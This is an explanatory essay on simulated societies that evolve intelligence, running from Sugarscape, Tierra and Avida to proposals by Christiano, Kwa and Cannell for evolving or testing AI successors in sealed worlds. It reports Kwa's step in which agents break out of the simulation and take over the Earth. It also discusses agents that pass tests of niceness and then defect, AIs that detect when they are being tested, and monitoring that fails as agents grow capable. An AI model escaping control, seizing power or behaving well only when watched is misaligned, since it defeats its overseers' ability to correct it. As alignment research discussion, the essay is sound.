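# Simulating societies that evolve intelligence and build AI: what they could show and their limits

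## What it means to simulate a society that builds AI

A simulation of a society that builds AI would begin with a computer program that defines an empty world with a space, a limited supply of energy, and fixed laws for how things move and change. The experimenters then add simple agents that copy themselves with small errors. Agents that gather more energy leave more copies, so the population changes over the generations. If the experiment goes far enough, some of the descendants learn, teach one another, develop customs and institutions, invent computers, and start researching artificial intelligence. The experimenters stop the program just before or when the agents build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and examine what the agents want and how their society works.

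AGI means an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, design a bridge and learn an unfamiliar trade from its manuals. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AGI will make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for a very long time. If so, a society may keep the goals and institutions it happens to have when it reaches AGI. That is a reason to study how those goals and institutions form in a society about to build AGI, but humanity has only its own history to learn from.

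A simulated history is one run of such a world, from its starting conditions to the moment it stops. The simulator is the people who run the world and their computer. The inhabitants are simulated agents. They form an evolved society if their behaviour came from selection inside the world and not from human data. No simulation has passed through all the stages from a bare world to AI research.

### The stages

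Each stage has to supply something that the next one needs.

1. A world with space, scarce energy and laws that stay the same. The laws must allow some structure to copy itself. They must also allow machines that compute, even though no agent will build one for a very long time.
2. Agents that replicate. Offspring must resemble their parents and yet differ from them slightly. Without resemblance a lucky improvement dies with its owner, and without difference there are no improvements.
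3. Selection, in which some variants leave more offspring than others. This leads towards intelligence only if the world holds problems that fixed reflexes handle badly, and if the inherited plan of the brain has room to grow.
4. Intelligence: agents that learn and plan within a lifetime. For culture to follow, they must also be able to watch and imitate one another, and generations must overlap.
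5. Culture: skills and knowledge that outlive the agents who found them and improve as they pass on. For institutions to follow, agents must recognise individuals, remember how they behaved and form expectations about what they will do.
6. Institutions. An institution is a rule or role that persists in a society because its members expect one another to keep to it. Money is an example: each trader accepts it in the belief that the next one will. To get from here to computers, a society needs enough surplus food to free specialists from farming, some way of keeping records, and projects that last longer than one life.
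7. Computers. AI research needs a good many of them, cheap enough to spare for experiments, and agents who see something to gain from it.
8. AI research, which ends the simulated history when the agents reach AGI or come close to it.

A society could stop at any of these steps, and in practice culture and institutions would probably develop together. Evidence exists for only a few of the steps.

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe a simulator built at Oxford and designed so that its world allows computers. They argue that agents in earlier simulated worlds could not reasonably communicate about mathematics or build advanced machines because those worlds were not expressive enough. They therefore added programmable robots, which agents can instruct by sending messages. To show that this world allows computation, the researchers programmed a row of robots by hand to carry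 out Rule 110, a simple recipe for updating a row of zeros and ones that can perform any computation given unlimited space. The agents that evolved in the simulator themselves got as far as rudimentary farming, tool use and signalling.

For culture, Lu and colleagues point to a simple model by Muthukrishna and others in which a small bias towards learning from others helps knowledge accumulate. The result is encouraging, but such models describe populations statistically and contain no agents that reason, so they don't show how easy it would be for evolved brains to accumulate knowledge this way.

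Institutions look harder to simulate. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reproduces the list that Kathleen Carley, Allen Newell and their colleagues drew up of what an artificial agent needs before it can stand in for a human in a social simulation. The agent must perceive and move; remember places, people and tasks; break a task into parts; and ask, answer and command. It must also have a model of the other agents and of the organisation it belongs to. Carley and Newell admitted that they had managed everything except these two models. Institutions depend on both, because an agent with no model of the others cannot expect anything of them.

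### Sugarscape

The best-known attempt to grow a society in a computer is Sugarscape, which the social scientist Joshua Epstein and the computer modeller Robert Axtell built in the 1990s. It is an agent-based model, a program in which many individuals, each with their own traits and rules, act on one another. The overall pattern emerges from these interactions, and no equation describes the society as a whole. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, adds that the agents in such models typically differ from one another, have no central authority directing them, deal mostly with their neighbours, and have limited information and computing power.

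In the simplest version, 250 agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Each cell has a limit of zero to four units of sugar. The sugar forms two hills with a valley between them and a desert around them. At every step, a cell that has been eaten regrows one unit, up to its limit. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, a mathematical analysis of the model, gives the rest of the settings. An agent starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar, burns 1 to 4 units a step, can see 1 to 6 cells away and has a maximum age of 60 to 100 steps, all drawn at random. Its only rule is to move to the free cell with the most sugar in sight and collect that sugar. An agent that runs out of sugar dies, and a newborn with fresh random traits appears somewhere on the grid to replace it.

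Wealth is spread fairly evenly at the start, but in JuliaDynamics' *Sugarscape*, a later version written in the programming language Julia, the distribution becomes skewed within a run of twenty steps. Most agents have little and a few have a great deal, although no rule in the program refers to inequality. Epstein and Axtell (1996) explain in *Growing Artificial Societies* that there is always a distribution of wealth because agents accumulate sugar all the time. An agent that nets two units a step for eighty steps dies 160 units richer than it began, while one that only covers its needs gains nothing. The richest agents tend to combine sharp sight with a low metabolism, and Epstein and Axtell found that those at the very top also had to start life high on a sugar hill and live long. Income, the sugar gathered in one period less the sugar burned, was much less skewed than wealth. According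 to MIT Technology Review, the skew in wealth persisted through many changes to the rules and the landscape.

This first Sugarscape stops at a very early stage. It has scarcity, variation and death, but newborns get random traits instead of inheriting them, so the population cannot evolve. Epstein and Axtell later added inheritance, tribes, combat, disease and trade in a second good, spice. Trade let the land support more agents and made their wealth more unequal. When several of these rules ran together, two distinct tribes filled the two hills, spread down into the valley as they grew, and fought when they met.

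All of this came out of rules that the programmers had written and the agents could not add to. One added rule let agents leave their sugar to their children. *The Gods of Sugarscape* (Peterson, 1996) reports that the population's average eyesight rose less with this rule than without it, because heirs with poor sight survived on their parents' sugar. So a custom can change the course of evolution. But this custom was not yet an institution, because it was a line of code that no agent could break or replace, and it held whether or not anyone expected it to.

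In 1996, researchers had not yet worked out how to make governments emerge in Sugarscape. Peterson quotes the economist Sidney Winter, who suspected that the approach might not get past some threshold without smarter agents. If he was right, intelligence has to come before government in a simulated history too.

### Evolution, goals and fidelity

Sugarscape's designers chose to make its agents simple. To get agents whose behaviour nobody wrote, researchers usually evolve them. The field that does this, artificial life, studies forms that exist only in a computer but mimic some of what living organisms do. In Tierra and Avida, two early systems, small computer programs compete for finite resources.

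In an evolutionary simulation, agents reproduce, pass on their traits with variation, and leave more or fewer descendants depending on how well they do. In JaxLife, a neural network controls each agent. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. Because energy is limited, networks that make agents good at eating and reproducing become common.

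What such agents end up wanting is a separate matter from what made their ancestors successful. A goal is what an agent's behaviour steers towards across varied situations. Suppose that agents evolve in a world where all food is red. Selection rewards eating, but the agents may come to seek red things, and they will go on doing so after the simulator scatters red stones. To learn an agent's goals, then, a simulator has to watch it in circumstances that its ancestors never met. Reading off what selection favoured is not enough. (In Sugarscape the difficulty does not arise, because the programmers wrote the search for sugar into every agent.)

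Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of a real world that matter to the question. A traffic model whose cars have no engines can have high fidelity for studying jams but be useless for studying how engines wear out. Greater fidelity takes more computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying two tables, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, takes about two billion FLOP, or about two seconds on a machine that runs at a speed of a billion FLOP per second.

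Lu and colleagues accept that a full-fidelity physics simulation of the whole Earth, run over billions of years, could produce beings as capable as humans, but they dismiss it as infeasible. Their simulator, JaxLife, leaves out chemistry, gives every agent the same body, and lets agents move by choosing a direction instead of working muscles. These simplifications assume that agents can develop reasoning without first evolving perception and control of their limbs. That may be true, but if the long process of evolving bodily control helped make human reasoning possible, a simulator would have to include it, which would take more computation. The farming and signalling seen so far are much too simple to show whether the assumption holds.

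### What the experiment is not

A simulated society that evolves and builds AI need not resemble any people who ever lived, so there is no historical record to check it against. An ancestor simulation, the kind that figures in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about whether we live in a simulation, has a particular past to reproduce. The Artificial Anasazi project, which Epstein describes, is a modest version. It set out to regrow the settlement of Long House Valley in Arizona between the years 800 and 1300. The team reconstructed water, drought and potential maize harvests for every hectare and every year. They placed artificial households where the real ones had stood in 800, let them farm and move by plausible rules, and compared the outcome with the archaeological record. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one did, but some households stayed, whereas the Anasazi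 left the valley altogether. Epstein takes this to mean that the land could still have supported them and that institutions or culture probably had a part in their departure. The mismatch was informative because the team had a record to compare the model with.

A role-play of today's AI laboratories is also different from a simulation of a society that builds AI. In the role-play, language models act as existing companies and choose each year from a short list of moves, such as buying chips or lobbying a government. The companies, the states and their rivalry exist from the start, and the models learned how companies behave from the vast amounts of human text they were trained on. The role-play may show something about how a race between laboratories could go, but it cannot show where goals and institutions come from, because it starts with both.

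The experiment also differs from an ordinary use of an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many variants of a program, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. An engineer who wants a robot to walk might score each variant by the distance it covers in a minute. The engineer chooses the task and the score, and the variants affect one another only by competing for a place in the next round. In an evolved society, nobody assigns scores. What counts as success depends on the land, the food and above all the other agents, and it shifts as they change.

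### Why anyone would run it

Simulators could want quite different things from the same world, and a run that serves one of them may be worthless for another.

One purpose of such a simulation is to explain how goals and institutions arise. Holme and Tsvetkova find that the most common reason early researchers gave for simulating people was to do experiments that were otherwise impossible. Rerunning the history of a civilization is certainly one such experiment. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", but he cautions that rules that generate a pattern are only a candidate explanation of it and may be a poor one. For example, a well-known formula draws a lifelike fern on a screen, but it draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how plants grow. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about Sugarscape,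 that a model can show norms arising from very primitive behaviour without showing how they actually arose.

Forecasting what our own society will do as it nears AGI is more demanding, because the simulated world has to resemble ours in whatever respects decide the outcome, and nobody knows which those are. Political scientists were simulating international crises and American presidential elections by the 1960s, and a simulator might hope to do the same for AGI. But Peterson reports that Epstein himself thinks models as bare as Sugarscape cannot make specific predictions.

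A simulator may instead want to test designs of minds. Engineers can then design the agents' brains and use a sealed simulated world to see how the agents treat one another before anyone releases them. Jake Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes this kind of test. The simulation can skip most of the early stages because it can start with agents that are already intelligent. Its resemblance to human history matters less than whether agents that behave well in the simulation will still do so after release.

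Finally, people might simulate a society in order to create it, not to study it. Some people who doubt that humans can give an AI the right goals have wondered whether to evolve a civilization with its own goals and let it succeed humanity, an idea the AI researcher Paul Christiano has discussed. We would not have to learn anything about ourselves from such a society. Its makers would have to judge whether its goals were good enough to trust it with the future, and they might be unable to reverse the decision.

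## Proposals to evolve a whole civilization in a computer

Paul Christiano set out the idea of evolving humanity's successors most fully in a 2018 essay. His main subject is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its makers want. In the essay, he asks whether it could ever be reasonable to let an unaligned AI, one that does not try to do what its makers want, become humanity's successor.

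### Christiano's exchange of worlds

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. This scale is debatable. One reader pointed out that an AI that spreads through space and has no moral value would be worse than extinction if valuable alien life could use the same stars.

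The definition concerns what a successor would do with the other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth, and that choice greatly affects how valuable alignment work seems. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that for a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the value of this work is very uncertain and may be close to zero. It finds alignment clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares especially about the human species or about people alive today.

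Christiano also warns that an AI can deserve kindness and still be a bad successor. If it is conscious, we should not mistreat it, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it does with the universe. He thinks people confuse these two questions because they picture AIs as our children. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads from star to star, maximizing something like profit.

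His case that some unaligned AIs would nevertheless qualify starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons that he would not want one country to cheat another. If humans cannot reliably align an AI, they may have to choose between a serious risk of extinction and giving the world to aliens who would do well with it. Christiano would find the argument for giving it away extremely compelling if the aliens came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we do, so that only chance had decided who was in a position to build whom. An ordinary AI does not come about in that way, so he imagines one that would:

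1. Start a simulation of Earth.
2. Wait, and restart as often as necessary, until evolution produces human-level intelligence and a civilization.
3. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world and hand them control.

In this plan, the AI is the simulated population itself, not a machine the population builds. When a reader asked how a less mature civilization could be more powerful than us, Christiano answered that it would run on computers at perhaps a thousand times our speed. It could soon overtake us, and a collapse of the Earth's ecology would not kill it. Its members would also be in a better position than humans to build an AI of their own, because the AI would not think much faster than they did. He compared this to humans being able to copy their minds into computers efficiently.

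Suppose every civilization in the universe did the same. Each would give up its own world for one in another civilization's simulation, and none would have to take the 10% risk of extinction.

Some civilizations, however, would accept a world without giving one up. Out of a hundred civilizations, fifty might hand over their worlds while the other fifty keep theirs and gamble on aligning an AI, which 45 survive. If the simulated civilizations have the same mix, half of the fifty worlds handed over go to generous civilizations and half to selfish ones. The generous kind ends up with 25 worlds, and the selfish kind has 70, counting the 45 that survived the gamble. Christiano proposes testing each simulated civilization for what he calls niceness, meaning that it would itself hand over its world instead of risking extinction, and releasing only those that pass. The generous kind then has fifty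 worlds and the selfish kind has 45.

Generosity alone is not enough to pass the test. One commenter observed that a civilization which would give its world to anyone would also give it to selfish civilizations, so handing it control is no better than handing control to a random civilization. The test therefore has to depend on whether the simulated civilization would run the same test on others. This makes the definition circular, since a nice civilization is one that releases nice civilizations. Another commenter suggested releasing the civilization with a probability equal to your estimate of the chance that it would follow this same rule. This commenter thought that the rule needed no complicated machinery and that predicting whether a civilization would follow it would not be very hard. Someone else replied that making a circular rule precise does take some machinery, and that the prediction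 would be hard.

Testing costs something too. If only one civilization in ten would accept the deal, the simulator has to evolve ten on average to find one, and the price goes up tenfold. To save computation, Christiano would not run the whole civilization up to the moment when it builds AI. He would simulate many individuals and groups as they make the decisions that matter, and guess the rest. For a civilization like ours, he thinks this might never require a population above 100,000. (Commenters disputed whether the simulator would have the computing power to follow a civilization that runs large simulations of its own.)

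### Why a selfish civilization might agree

Christiano argues that handing over a world can be a good deal for the giver, even though the strangers who benefit cannot send anything back. His argument depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position. Before a civilization knows whether it will be the simulator or the simulated, it would prefer that everyone hand over control, because it would then be sure to get a world in either role. So it should hand over its world even after it learns that it is the simulator.

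Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. If a civilization knows that it is in the real world, its generosity will not cause anyone elsewhere to release it, so this theory gives it no selfish reason to be generous. But Christiano points out that the civilization has little reason to think it is in the real world. It may be in a simulation, with someone watching to see whether it is nice. In that case, trying to hand control to a simulated civilization would get it released.

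A small calculation, which is not Christiano's, shows how much this reasoning needs. Let *q* be the probability that the civilization is inside a test. Count a world of its own as 1, the gamble on AI as 0.9, and a failed test as 0. Let *v* be the value it places on a world that strangers control. Agreeing is better when

*q* + (1 − *q*)*v* > 0.9(1 − *q*).

A civilization that cares nothing for strangers (*v* = 0) should agree only if *q* is above about 47%. If it values a stranger's flourishing at 0.8, *q* only needs to be just over 9%. The argument is therefore much stronger for a civilization that already has some goodwill towards aliens. A commenter warned that this reasoning could count the same intuition twice. The golden rule may appeal to us only because it is a good policy, in which case we should not also treat it as one of our values and raise *v*. Christiano replied that the intuition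 came before any separation between values and decision theory, and that explaining it by one would partly weaken it as evidence about the other.

He names two further conditions. The simulator must be able to judge the civilization's intentions accurately, and the civilization must not be able to look nice and then defect. Nobody has shown how to meet either. One commenter thought that predicting alien societies might be about as hard as alignment, since anyone who could do it could perhaps use the same knowledge to align an AI. The reply was that a simulator able to rerun evolution could test the aliens in a vast range of situations and even recruit some of them to explain the others. That would help with honest aliens, but much less with a society that had guessed the purpose of the test.

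Christiano doubts that it matters morally if the simulated planets are 10% smaller than the real ones, or if the simulator picks some of evolution's lucky accidents by hand to save time. The test of niceness places stricter demands on the simulation, because the civilization has to believe that it evolved naturally. He suggests evolving life by a method that takes less computation, then moving it to a world with a convincing fossil record and sky.

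Christiano does not recommend the plan. He calls it "a hideously intractable way to make an AI" and admits that it is insane. Even if someone knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it lets humans keep thinking before they do anything irreversible. He uses the simulated civilization to argue that at least one kind of unaligned AI might be a good successor. If so, there may be others that are easier to build, and finding them would give humanity a second plan in case alignment fails.

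### Keeping only what shapes human values

In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (2022), Thomas Kwa tries to turn Christiano's thought experiment into something closer to a project. Kwa had spent about 25 hours on the idea and gave it less than a 20% chance of being good.

Kwa addresses people who hold three beliefs. The first is that alignment has much less than a 50% chance of success, largely because nobody knows how to put human values into an AI. The second is that human evolution and culture did produce a general intelligence with human values, so at least one process is known to work. The third is that moderate changes to that process would not have ruined the result. Kwa had heard people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, guess that an AI serving the values of elephants, or of aliens from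 an environment like ours, would be perhaps half as good as one serving humanity's considered values. Those are roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Given unlimited computing power, one could follow Christiano and simulate everything. Without it, Kwa proposes to copy only those features of the human past that were necessary for human values. For example, it may matter that genes determine the layout of the brain, that people can learn what others think by questioning them, or that humans form lasting couples and so fall in love. The plan then goes as follows:

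1. Find the features that probably shaped human values.
2. If alignment looks intractable, design a training procedure that contains the most important of them. It could be a series of environments in which social agents learn by trial and error.
3. Run the procedure once there is more evidence that alignment is failing.
4. As the agents approach human ability, modify them or breed them selectively to bring them closer to human values.
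5. Let them become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone builds a misaligned AI by other means.

That last step is startling, and it explains why so much depends on the values that the agents have by then.

The most serious objection to any such plan is that human values may be fragile, a thesis popularized by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dialing nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. In the same way, a future that keeps all of our values except the love of novelty might consist of people replaying one perfect experience forever. If losing a single value can do that much harm, a future shaped by aliens who share most of our values may be little better than one shaped by a machine that shares none.

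Kwa accepts that the list of human values is fragile in this sense, but argues that the process that produced them may not be. A slightly different evolutionary history need not delete a single value, such as novelty, and leave the rest of the list unchanged. If the agents still face changing surroundings and benefit from exploring them, they will probably end up liking some kind of novelty, even if it isn't exactly the kind we like. Kwa thinks it quite possible that reproducing fewer than a hundred features of human evolution would recover half of the value.

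But he sees how this could be wrong. Complexity theorists measure how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. "Simulate evolution with these hundred features" is a short program, so it could not produce human values if they are complicated in this sense. The values might depend on a great many accidents that nobody can now identify.

There is not much evidence either way. Humans are the only known case of evolution producing human values, and we can't tell from one case how often it would do so. A reader of Kwa's post suggested a middle position, that rerunning evolution from chimpanzees might well produce creatures with values fairly similar to ours, but a run starting from the first self-copying molecules would have little chance. The same reader noted that even people from nearly identical cultures disagree about whether simulated minds matter morally.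 In a future full of simulated minds, that disagreement could determine whether most of them live well or badly. Values that look almost the same today could therefore lead to very different futures, which seems to me the best reason to doubt that "half as good" is a safe guess.

After fragility, Kwa sets five more conditions. Developing the plan must be easier than solving alignment, and the actual training procedure must preserve the values that a perfect simulation would have produced. The plan must not cost so much more than ordinary AI development that others finish first. The agents must not go on to build an unaligned AI of their own. Finally, the work must not give humans new techniques that lead to unaligned AI.

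If each of the six conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all six would hold about 12% of the time. If the plan then yielded half the value of an aligned AI, its expected value would be about 6% of an aligned AI's. It would therefore beat an attempt at alignment only if that attempt had less than about a 6% chance of success. If each condition had a 60% chance, this threshold would fall to a little over 2%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the plan makes sense only to someone who is very pessimistic about alignment.

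Kwa himself expects the plan to fail because it would be too expensive. He thinks developers might pay for three times the computation of an ordinary unaligned AGI, but perhaps not for a thousand times. Every feature left out saves money but may also remove some of the values. He puts some hope in the selective breeding at the end, which in the best case could be as strong as the selection that turned wolves into dogs.

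One commenter thought the plan does far more than necessary. The commenter argued that most human values emerge when agents repeatedly meet in situations where both can gain, so researchers could look for a dislike of betrayal or a habit of fair dealing in much simpler worlds. Respect for weaker creatures would be harder to get this way, since they have little to offer in return, and a sense of beauty would be harder still. Another commenter made nearly the opposite complaint, that once the designers have replaced evolution with a standard training algorithm, childhood with downloaded memories, and the ancestral landscape with a video game, they are "basically training a neural net to do things that seem nice".

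The objection about what happens after release is harder to answer. Kwa gives four reasons why the agents would not build a dangerous AI. Humans can warn them, they would find it easier to improve themselves than to design an AGI from nothing, their world can lack the spare hardware and economic incentives, and the simulator can stop the run if they try. A commenter replied that they could still build one after leaving the simulation, when the simulator could no longer stop them and they would face real-world incentives. Competition might then favour minds without social instincts or the other things that make a life worth living, whether the agents built such minds or turned themselves into them. The commenter thought the plan would succeed only by a very low standard, something like being no worse than a hot-tempered psychopath raised on an alien planet. By that standard, he was fairly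 optimistic about ordinary alignment too.

### Cannell's test worlds

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jake Cannell proposes testing the minds of agents in sealed simulated worlds and normally keeping the agents there. He calls these worlds simboxes, short for simulation sandboxes. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, a better one might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be as rich as a film. Agents would be born in the simbox, learn, cooperate and compete until one gained enough power to decide what happened to the others.

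Cannell defines alignment as how far one agent steers the world where the others would steer it if they could. To measure this, the designers arrange situations in which an agent's interests conflict with those of other agents, such as when it owns the only boat in a village and the river floods. Randomly chosen panels of human judges, who can read the agent's past and present thoughts, watch what it does and score it. The designers combine the scores and train a narrow AI to predict them, so that they can grade far more situations than the judges could. The agent never receives its scores, so it cannot learn to please the judges.

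Scores early in life would mean little, since a selfish child can become a generous adult. Cannell therefore wants the best designs to face a final choice. The winning agent can use powerful magic to bring back all the others and give them lasting power, but it must die to do so. Or it can rule the world forever, and everyone else dies permanently. This represents the choice a powerful AI might one day have to make about humans.

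He adds a second measure that needs no human judge. Several worlds run in parallel, each with a different winner. At the end, the simulator copies out the other agents, including the dead, lets them inspect the worlds and asks which one they would like to live in. A winner does well if the losers choose its world. The idea resembles the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, used in auctions, which measures how much one participant's decision helps or harms the others.

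Christiano would evolve the minds because he wants a civilization that came about as ours did. Kwa would evolve them because he assumes that nobody can write human values into a machine. Cannell would design them instead, because he believes that evolution has already approximately solved the problem by giving mammals empathy and love, and that engineers can copy the solution.

His agents start out selfish. They seek empowerment, researchers' term for influence over what an agent will observe later. Somebody with tools, friends and money has much more of it than a prisoner in a cell. The drive is useful because it leads a young agent to learn about the world without anybody rewarding each step. As the agent grows up among others, it also has to predict them, so it forms an internal model of what they want. The engineers then connect that model to the agent's own motivation, so that by adulthood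 it wants others to get what they want, or at least to have the power to get it.

The right part of the network to connect is hard to find, because learning could put it anywhere. Cannell thinks brains solve this with crude inborn circuits that respond to roughly the right things and attach to the better circuits that develop through learning. This can go wrong, as when a newly hatched gosling imprints on a person instead of a goose. Engineers, unlike evolution, could raise some agents, find the circuit that represents what others want, trim it, and install it in the next generation as a guide. Cannell acknowledges that balancing the change from selfishness to altruism would still be tricky, which is why he wants so many tests.

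Cannell's simulated worlds have low technology, with magic in its place. A good system of magic gives clever agents something difficult to master, and lets a designer include counterparts of nuclear weapons without waiting for an industrial revolution. Religion is a bigger worry, because an agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to be good, so its score no longer shows whether it is altruistic. Cannell would therefore write worlds whose religions either have no judgement after death or base it on arbitrary rules, though he admits that human societies have repeatedly drifted towards belief in judgement. He is confident that the agents would never work out that they are in a simulation, but *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them.

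An earlier proposal of the same kind, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, concedes that superintelligent agents would become harder to monitor and more likely to notice flaws in their world. It suggests promoting the best and most ethical agents into the real world before that becomes a problem. Cannell would also test agents up to human level or a bit beyond, and extrapolate from there. But a simbox can't measure whether altruism at that level predicts altruism in a much more capable agent.

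The test also doesn't show whether the winner cares about minds unlike its own. The winner saves other simulated agents, much like itself, with whom it grew up. A mind that loved its own kind and was indifferent to everyone else could make the same sacrifice and get a perfect score. Cannell intends his agents to care about any being that has aims of its own, but to check this the designers would have to fill the worlds with many different kinds of minds, including some that are weak and strange to the winner.

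### What would count as success

The same simulated history could be a success by one author's standard and a failure by another's. Suppose a run produces a warm, inventive people who look after one another, love music and distrust strangers. They would fail Christiano's test because they would never give their world to aliens. Kwa might be delighted with them. A mind from this society might also do very well in Cannell's final choice if it counted the others as its own people.

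Christiano and Kwa also differ on how good a successor must be. One half as good as an aligned AI may satisfy Kwa, but Christiano's definition requires one more than 90% as good, if an unaligned AI and extinction both count as zero. Christiano compares the successor with a gamble that usually goes well, while Kwa compares it with an attempt at alignment that probably fails. Cannell's standard applies to a design rather than a people. He thinks perfect alignment is a fool's errand and would be content with minds as altruistic as the most altruistic humans. He could reach that result even if every world he ran ended badly, as long as he learned from the failures which designs to discard.

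None of the three proposals lets the simulated society build AGI. Christiano would stop the simulation shortly before that point and try to predict what the civilization would have done. Kwa wants his agents to improve themselves instead, and would halt the run if they began work on an AGI. Cannell's simulated worlds contain no computers.

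## What agents evolved from scratch have done so far

Experiments with evolving agents have covered only the first few of the eight stages between a bare world and AI research. They differ in how much the researchers built in at the start, so the same result can mean more in one experiment than in another.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a block of computer memory in which small programs copy themselves and compete for room. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treats the memory as living space and processor time as energy. The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and the programs take short turns on the processor. Mistakes in copying produce mutants. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts killing programs, mainly those that are old or make many errors.

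Ray wrote the first program himself. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself, because he had intended it just for debugging the simulator. It measured its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of that size, and ran a copying routine, which also had a marker. A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

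Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One arose when a single error turned the marker of the copying routine into a duplicate of the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. When the offspring searched for one, it found a neighbour's and ran it. The parasite had less to copy than its host and could outcompete it. But once hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to find a routine and died, and the hosts recovered.

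Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way round it. Other programs then evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with those of the program. The parasite's processor time then went into copying that program. These programs drove the parasites extinct. In the uniform population that remained, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only beside a similar neighbour. Later, 27-instruction cheats evolved that sat between two such neighbours and took control as it passed from one to the other.

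Ray designed none of these relationships, but all of them are ways of getting copied, because a program in Tierra can't succeed in any other way. The programs had nothing to learn about their world except what other programs were doing.

### Rewards for logic in Avida

The physicist Christoph Adami saw Tierra as a proof of concept. According to *Digital Evolution* (2003), he wanted a system for controlled experiments, comparable to the bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski was studying. He developed Avida, in which programs can earn extra processor time by solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce an ability that depends on many parts working together.

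Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Each newborn program replaced either its parent or a program in a neighbouring cell, so the population stayed the same size. An instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing each time a program copied it. Each copy of the program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A run lasted nearly 16,000 generations of the original program.

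The programs could read strings of 32 zeros and ones and output a new string. Their language contained only one logic operation, NAND, so they had to build all other logic functions from it. If a program's output was the right answer for one of nine logic functions, the program ran 2ⁿ times as fast, where *n* is the minimum number of NANDs needed to build that function.

| Function | The output has a 1 wherever | Speed multiplied by |
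|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input has a 0 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| OR-NOT | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 8 |
| AND-NOT | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | neither input is 1 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one input is 1 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 32 |

The factors multiply, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as an equally long program that performed none. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, and only if every bit of its answer was correct. The hardest function is EQU, and the shortest program for it that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions.

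Of the 50 populations with all nine rewards, 23 evolved EQU. The researchers also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of these evolved it, although each tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million for the populations with all nine rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without the smaller rewards nothing guided the search towards EQU.

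EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were rewarded, but no particular one was necessary. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, testing all 36 possible combinations in ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when all the simpler functions were rewarded, and the difference could be due to chance.

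The researchers traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these steps, 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The 110th destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever had the resulting genome. Yet when the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. That program had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU, but 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions, so evolution had mostly reused existing parts.

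Lenski and colleagues rewarded the steps that led to EQU, and a critic might object that this biased the experiment towards success. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features evolve by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good defence of Darwin, but it leaves a problem for anyone designing a simulated history. In Avida the researchers could list nine functions and choose a reward for each. Nobody could write such a list for all the steps from finding food to building a computer, so the simulated world itself would have to make enough of those steps useful to the agents.

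### Farms, beaches and predators

JaxLife has no list of rewards. Lu and colleagues ran a world with 128 agents and 32 robots for about 65,000 steps on a single graphics processor, and observed simple farming and signalling. The agents made diagonal strips of land more fertile and travelled along them. Robots that the agents influenced moved along the same strips and raised the yield further. Energy use rose sharply, then fell again when the strips later collapsed.

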